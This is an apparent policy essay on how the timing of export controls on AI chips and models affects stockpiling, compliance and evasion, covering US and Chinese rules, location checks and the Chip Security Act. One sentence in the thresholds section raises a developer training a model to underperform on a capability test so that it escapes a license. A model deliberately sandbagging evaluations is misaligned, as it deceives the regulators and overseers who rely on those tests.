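| Automatic coverage of affiliates | Sellers | Listing of the parent company | Purchases through new subsidiaries | Ownership checks on customers | Hidden owners and minority stakes |
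| Thresholds that update or depend on tests | Agency or testers | A ranking or test result | Redesigned chips and unreleased models | Testing and uncertainty | Developers aim just below the line |
| Expiry unless renewed | Agency or legislature | The effective date | None by itself | Repeated decisions | Buyers wait for the end |
| Interim registration | Exporters | Publication of the draft | None directly | Paperwork | Exporters register and ship anyway |
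| Voluntary access before release | Developer | The planned release date | Public use and downloads | Staff time and possible delay | The developer declines |
| Location checks | Chipmakers, data centers and auditors | A law passed well in advance | Smuggling after export | Engineering and inspections | Faked evidence and older chips |

### Immediate effect and savings clauses

A savings clause reduces the benefit of an immediate ban. If 500 Marlows are at sea when the ban starts and the clause lets them land, the company runs short after 15 days instead of at once. If the clause covered every signed order, a company with 6,000 chips on order could keep operating for 180 days. Buyers would also start signing orders at the first rumor of a ban, since an order usually ties up less money than a chip. The November 2026 remote-access rule avoided this by protecting only certain shipments already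 under way.

Exemptions for small orders can let chips through in a similar way. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) warned that the AI Diffusion Rule let buyers in many countries order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without review. Ten shell companies could have ordered 17,000 between them.

When a rule takes effect immediately, the main burden falls on lawful sellers, some of whom told GAO that they stopped exporting until they understood earlier rules. An agency can reduce this burden by exempting clearly harmless buyers in the rule itself. Delaying the whole rule would help those buyers, but it would also help the rule's target.

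Public comments can come after a rule takes effect, but they are less useful then. Officials have less reason to fix a rule that already does most of what they wanted, and the companies it harmed by mistake have already lost sales.

### Staged dates

A staged control should first restrict whatever buyers can stockpile. For example, a government could ban shipments of the Marlow today and give sellers 90 days to set up a new record-keeping system. If the ban took effect after the 90 days instead, buyers would have that time to stockpile.

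When a rule takes effect in stages, suppliers can rush out shipments before the last deadline. Samsung may have rushed its final deliveries to China in the month between the release of the December 2024 memory rule and its last compliance deadline. The EU AI Act's stages were longer but carried little of this risk, because its duties for general-purpose models mostly involve paperwork.

Long stages also give a new administration time to abandon a control, as happened with the AI Diffusion Rule. That may be an advantage if the rule was bad, but a government that wants its control to last should try to have at least part of it in effect before an election.

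### Private letters followed by a public rule

A letter lets a government stop the largest seller before a rule for everyone takes effect. BIS has done this twice with Nvidia. In 2022 it sent the letter 42 days before it released the chip rule, and in 2023 it told Nvidia to comply 25 days before the official start date. If buyers were tripling their purchases, the 2023 letter blocked 75 days' worth of sales at the normal rate.

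Letters to large public companies rarely stay private, because investors need to know about lost sales. Nvidia disclosed the 2022 letter after five days, which gave customers of every other chipmaker 51 days' warning before the general chip controls began. A buyer that tripled its purchases from another chipmaker during those 51 days would have had enough chips for 153 days, if the chipmaker could supply them.

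The public rule should therefore follow quickly. A law could make each letter lapse after, say, 60 days unless the agency published an equivalent rule. This would also address some complaints in Congress about unequal treatment. However, an agency short of drafting staff might have to let useful letters lapse.

Letters work best against a service that one company runs, as the June 2026 letter to Anthropic showed, and much less well against goods with many sellers.

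### Automatic coverage of affiliates

Automatic coverage, as in the suspended Affiliates Rule, extends controls to a listed company's majority-owned subsidiaries without waiting for the next update to the Entity List. A seller has to refuse a new subsidiary from the day it opens.

The seller then has to find out who owns its customer. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) recommend that exporters use specialized platforms to search corporate filings for hidden links to restricted companies. They rate such checks as only moderately effective and note that the checks work before a sale but can't monitor the buyer afterward.

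Targets of an ownership rule can also see how to avoid it. A listed parent that cuts its stake from 60 to 49 percent could free the subsidiary from the rule if no other listed company holds a share. Smugglers can also hide the owner entirely. Both methods take time and paperwork, so the rule should still catch buyers who now need only a new company name to avoid controls.

### Thresholds that update or depend on tests

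Fixed compute thresholds go out of date as training runs grow. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the computing used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate it rises tenfold in 20 months, so a threshold set at the level of the leading models soon covers models well behind them. The act allows the threshold to be updated but has no formula for doing so automatically.

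A government should raise the threshold if it wants to track the most advanced models, but lower it if it wants to contain a fixed ability, because developers need less computing for that ability each year. If better algorithms halve the requirement every nine months, as they did in image recognition, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in 30 months. A threshold that rose automatically would exempt models with that ability just as more developers became able to train them.

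China's October 2026 draft includes a threshold that updates itself: a place in the world's top ten models by ability. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, lists this as one of three tests, any one of which makes a model's core technology restricted. The other two are at least 10^26 operations and at least 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the top ten. The draft would still exempt it in practice, because DeepSeek has already released the weights. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 exceeds the parameter threshold and gets no such exemption because it is closed.

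A model's rank doesn't measure how dangerous it is. If eleven models could all carry out the same serious cyberattack, one of them would fall outside the top ten, and a smaller model could meet none of the three tests. The result also depends on who does the ranking, since different indexes put Kimi K3 between 1.2 and 5.3 months behind the US frontier.

A control could instead start when a model passes a particular test. Suppose the government required a license for any model that completed AISI's 32-step network attack in at least half of its attempts. In July 2026, two leading US models would have needed a license, but Kimi K3 would not have. AISI and CAISI published those results before the planned release of Kimi K3's weights, so testing can be fast enough to finish before a release.

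A harder problem is that the US government can't require a license from a Chinese developer that publishes its own weights. Another is that a developer could train a model to do badly on the test, and someone might later restore the ability with further training.

### Expiry unless renewed

An expiry date limits the harm from a mistaken control, though it doesn't make the control faster. It may let officials act on weaker evidence, because a bad rule will end without anyone having to repeal it.

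But buyers can use a stockpile to wait out a temporary control. Suppose the ban on the Marlow lasts one year. With 120 days' notice, the company's stockpile would cover the first 8 months, and the shortage would last only 4. With 30 days' notice the shortage would last 10 months, and with no notice it would last all 12. A short-lived control therefore needs a short lead time.

A control with an expiry clause ends if officials do nothing. The Affiliates Rule, by contrast, will resume when its suspension ends on January 10, 2027, unless BIS extends the suspension again. Either kind of deadline gives the other government a date to bargain over.

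A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson says officials will remove technologies from the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports as they become outdated, in a question-and-answer session carried by state television (央视新闻, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). This gives exporters less protection than a fixed end date, because an item stays on the list until someone removes it.

### China's interim registration

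China's draft export controls combine a public comment period with a duty that starts immediately. On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and its science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of banned or restricted technology exports. Twenty-three concern AI, including models, agents and computing clusters, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The public had 30 days to comment, until November 15.

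With an ordinary proposal, exporters could have used that month, and however long officials took afterward, to send abroad any technology they expected the final list to restrict. The ministries instead told them to register each export of a listed technology beforehand. This duty began on the day of the announcement and lasts until the final list takes effect. There is no savings clause, so it also applies to exports already under way.

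A company must register before selling a listed technology abroad or licensing it for use there, and before a foreign party gains ownership or control of the technology. On the form, the company identifies the two parties and the destination, describes the technology and its use, and gives the expected price. The ministry can require registration in other cases by issuing a notice.

The announcement describes no approval step, so an exporter that registers can apparently go ahead. Registration would not stop a rush to export before the final list, but the ministry would see who was exporting what. In 第一财经's *对拟增列的技术实施出口前登记管理的主要考虑和具体要求是什么？* (2026), a Chinese business news report, the ministry said it wanted registration to help it learn what exporters needed, manage exports better and guard against risks. Exporters have to judge for themselves whether a technology is on the list, so the records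 will miss some exports because of honest mistakes as well as evasion.

The first companies to register, DeepSeek and fellow Chinese developer MiniMax, had done so for open-source release and overseas licensing by October 22, six days after the duty began, according to 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026). 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) reported that MiniMax's filing included some models it had not yet released.

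*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) attributes the news of the registrations to an account linked to state television, which also said AI companies could continue their business "as usual." Both companies are famous and the government wants to present them as success stories, so their experience is weak evidence of how long a small exporter would wait. But the founder of one AI start-up told 财联社 that unclear limits had previously made smaller companies cautious abroad, and that the registrations gave them an example to follow.

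Once the list is final, exporters of restricted technologies will need licenses. 谢 and 黄 (2026) explain in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua, that the requirement covers installing a restricted model on computers abroad but not serving foreign customers through an app, a website or a programming interface. Companies that release AI technology as open source would get a nearly automatic license.

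The draft exempts technology that is already public, so a developer that expected to lose the right to publish could release its weights early, and nobody could take them back. A quick license for open-source release weakens the incentive to release early, but the list will then do little to slow open release, which is the fastest kind of diffusion.

Large companies had much more notice than the announcement suggests. By late July, nearly 12 weeks before registration began, Trivium China was discussing reports that the ministry had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls. The ministry says it consulted major companies and industry groups before publishing the draft. This probably improved the text, but it also gave the best-connected exporters the most time to prepare.

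The burden extends well beyond AI laboratories. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) cites trade lawyer Ting Peng, who expects the controls to affect cross-border investments, corporate deals and intellectual property sales, particularly in biopharmaceuticals.

Chinese officials had already acted late to control the ownership of an AI company. Manus, which develops an AI agent, moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and Meta announced in December that it would buy the company. China banned the purchase the following April, and Manus announced in August that the deal was off, as 荣 recounts. Registration would warn officials of a similar sale, but the warning might come too late to keep the staff in China.

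BIS could adapt this idea for chips. Suppose it proposed the ban on the Marlow and took comments for 60 days. Without other limits, the cloud company would buy 6,000 chips and run short after 180 days. If sellers had to register each sale, BIS would see the surge and could send the sellers letters that started the ban early. If it also capped each buyer at its usual monthly purchases, the company would get 2,000 chips and run short on day 60. The comment period would then allow two months of ordinary sales but no stockpile. The cap itself would have to start without warning.

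### The executive order of June 2, 2026

The US executive order of June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary process in which developers can give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before its release. The developer chooses the release date and could offer the full 30 days or much less.

The order's main advantage is that officials can find a dangerous ability before the public has it. This is most valuable for open-weight models, because their weights can't be recalled after release. The order does nothing about a rival already close to the same ability, and it doesn't cover the period when only the developer's staff have the model. For Mythos Preview, a 30-day window before the announcement would have opened about two weeks after Anthropic's staff first had access.

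Thirty days is enough time to run tests and send a letter, but not to issue a typical rule or finish a license review that takes the full 90 days. If officials shared what they learned with companies that run vulnerable systems, the extra month would also lengthen the adaptation buffer. Open-weight models have recently been four to seven months behind the leading models on cyber abilities, so a month would give defenders 14 to 25 percent more time.

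The burden on developers is fairly light if they hand over a finished model that they would be testing anyway. It grows if the government asks them to wait, because a month is a long time in a market where rivals often release new models. They also have to trust officials with valuable secrets.

The least careful developers, whose participation matters most, have the least reason to join a voluntary process. The government can discourage refusal by threatening a mandatory control, and BIS made that threat credible when it used its letter power ten days after the order. But foreign developers that publish their own weights can ignore both the process and the threat.

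The order on Anthropic's models is not a fair test of the process, because a full 30-day period before Fable 5's release on June 9 would have started on May 10, more than three weeks before the executive order existed. The episode does show that early access is of limited use if officials accept a release and change their minds three days later. A better process would require officials to raise any objection before the release date, unless new evidence appears.

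### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Officials who suspect smuggling can't check where chips are unless someone has already prepared a way to do it. *Tracking AI Chips*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, describes location verification as a key proposal for stronger enforcement.

One way to check a chip's location is for a trusted server to send it a message and time the reply, which the chip signs to prove its identity. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 4 milliseconds can be at most 600 kilometers away, and therefore isn't in mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, since the network may be busy.

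Avellar and Grunewald say this method could be ready in about a year. They rate it highly effective and relatively cheap because it uses security features that chips already have. It provides little information about chips in transit or in a warehouse that haven't been installed yet. They suggest using it as a continuous first check and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

Inspections also have weaknesses. According to the indictment involving the server maker Super Micro, the defendants replaced smuggled servers with nonworking copies that had manufacturer labels and serial numbers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. An inspector needs to test the equipment and know in advance which chips should be there. BIS's export records show how many chips a company has received, but not how many it still holds.

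BIS also lacks the staff to inspect widely. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the $450 million the administration has requested for 2027 would be enough. They propose using accredited private auditors, but BIS would first have to create an accreditation system.

More ambitious hardware needs far more time. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to meter their own computing would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread, so a decision made today would produce broad coverage in 5.5 to 8 years. That delay is a good reason to fund the research now, but these chips can't help with a control that has to work next year.

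The Chip Security Act would require location checks for exported AI chips. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. In mid-November it was one of three chip-security bills being considered for the annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Negotiators expected to produce the defense bill's final text in December.

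The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on chips that companies export or transfer abroad. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that Commerce could choose among several kinds of mechanism, including signals from the chip and "periodic" inspections. Rehman, who has no legal background, argues that inspections should instead be random or come at very short notice, because a company that knows the date can hide the evidence, a point the Super Micro allegations support.

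Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long and notes that the original bill had shorter ones. The year is a maximum, so Commerce could move faster, but if the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the requirement might not start until the end of 2027. Smugglers would have a reason to buy unmonitored chips before then, though most lawful buyers would not.

Growth in chip sales would gradually reduce the problem of older chips. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, then one year after the requirement began, chips sold before it would make up 40 percent of all AI computing power ever sold, and after two years, 16 percent. Commerce could reduce the problem further by persuading or requiring current owners to turn on the security features their chips already have.

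### The argument over notice

Chip companies want more time to comply, and they have a good case for some duties. Sellers can't check the owners of every customer on the day a rule appears, and an untested tracking system could fail or block lawful use. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, called the Chip Security Act's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

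Nvidia belongs to that association, but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America, relaying his interview with MIT Technology Review, notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment. Foster has a reason to stress the admission, but his account fits Avellar and Grunewald's view that simpler checks could be ready in about a year. Chip companies also earn money from sales before a deadline, so their estimates of how long they need deserve some suspicion.

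Anthropic argued the opposite in its comment of April 29, 2025, about two weeks before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. It asked the government to keep the rule and its deadlines in place while revising it. It warned that any pause would "almost certainly" lead to more stockpiling and weaken whatever replaced the rule. It expected extremely powerful AI by 2027, so each month of delay seemed harmful.

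Anthropic said that Chinese companies were stockpiling aggressively before the rule's May deadline, but gave no figures. Its figures were for the H20 and chipmaking equipment, which other controls covered. They support the idea that buyers generally hurry before a deadline, but they don't show how much harm a pause in this rule would have done.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest, because it competes with Chinese developers and needs many chips. In its comment, Anthropic described the supply available to US laboratories as constrained. The rule could have left more chips for American buyers by limiting how many went to data centers in many other countries. A year later, when the control was on Anthropic's own models, it called for a clear and open process set by law. The two positions are compatible, since customers can't stockpile access to a model on Anthropic's servers, but companies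 on both sides tend to favor the timing that suits their business.

The most sensible compromise is to ban shipments to the target at once, then give other companies several months to set up ownership checks and tracking. Industry's complaints about confusion would still apply to the ban, so its text has to be short and officials have to answer questions quickly.

Getting allies to join is the strongest reason to delay a ban. If US companies supply 60 of every 100 machines that China buys and allied companies supply the rest, a US ban alone can block up to 60. If allied companies can replace those machines, the ban mainly shifts the sales to them. But waiting ten months for allies blocks no sales in the meantime, and gives buyers time to stockpile if the talks leak.

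When allies impose controls at different times, China can stock up before the later controls begin. From January to August 2023, just before the Dutch controls began, China imported $3.2 billion of chipmaking machines from the Netherlands, according to figures Anthropic cited. That was 96 percent more than in the same months of 2022. Some of the increase was ordinary expansion, but part was probably stockpiling. Governments do best if they agree in private and start their controls on the same day. If the talks drag on, the United States should probably act alone on machines that only its own companies make, and wait for its allies on machines that China can easily buy elsewhere.
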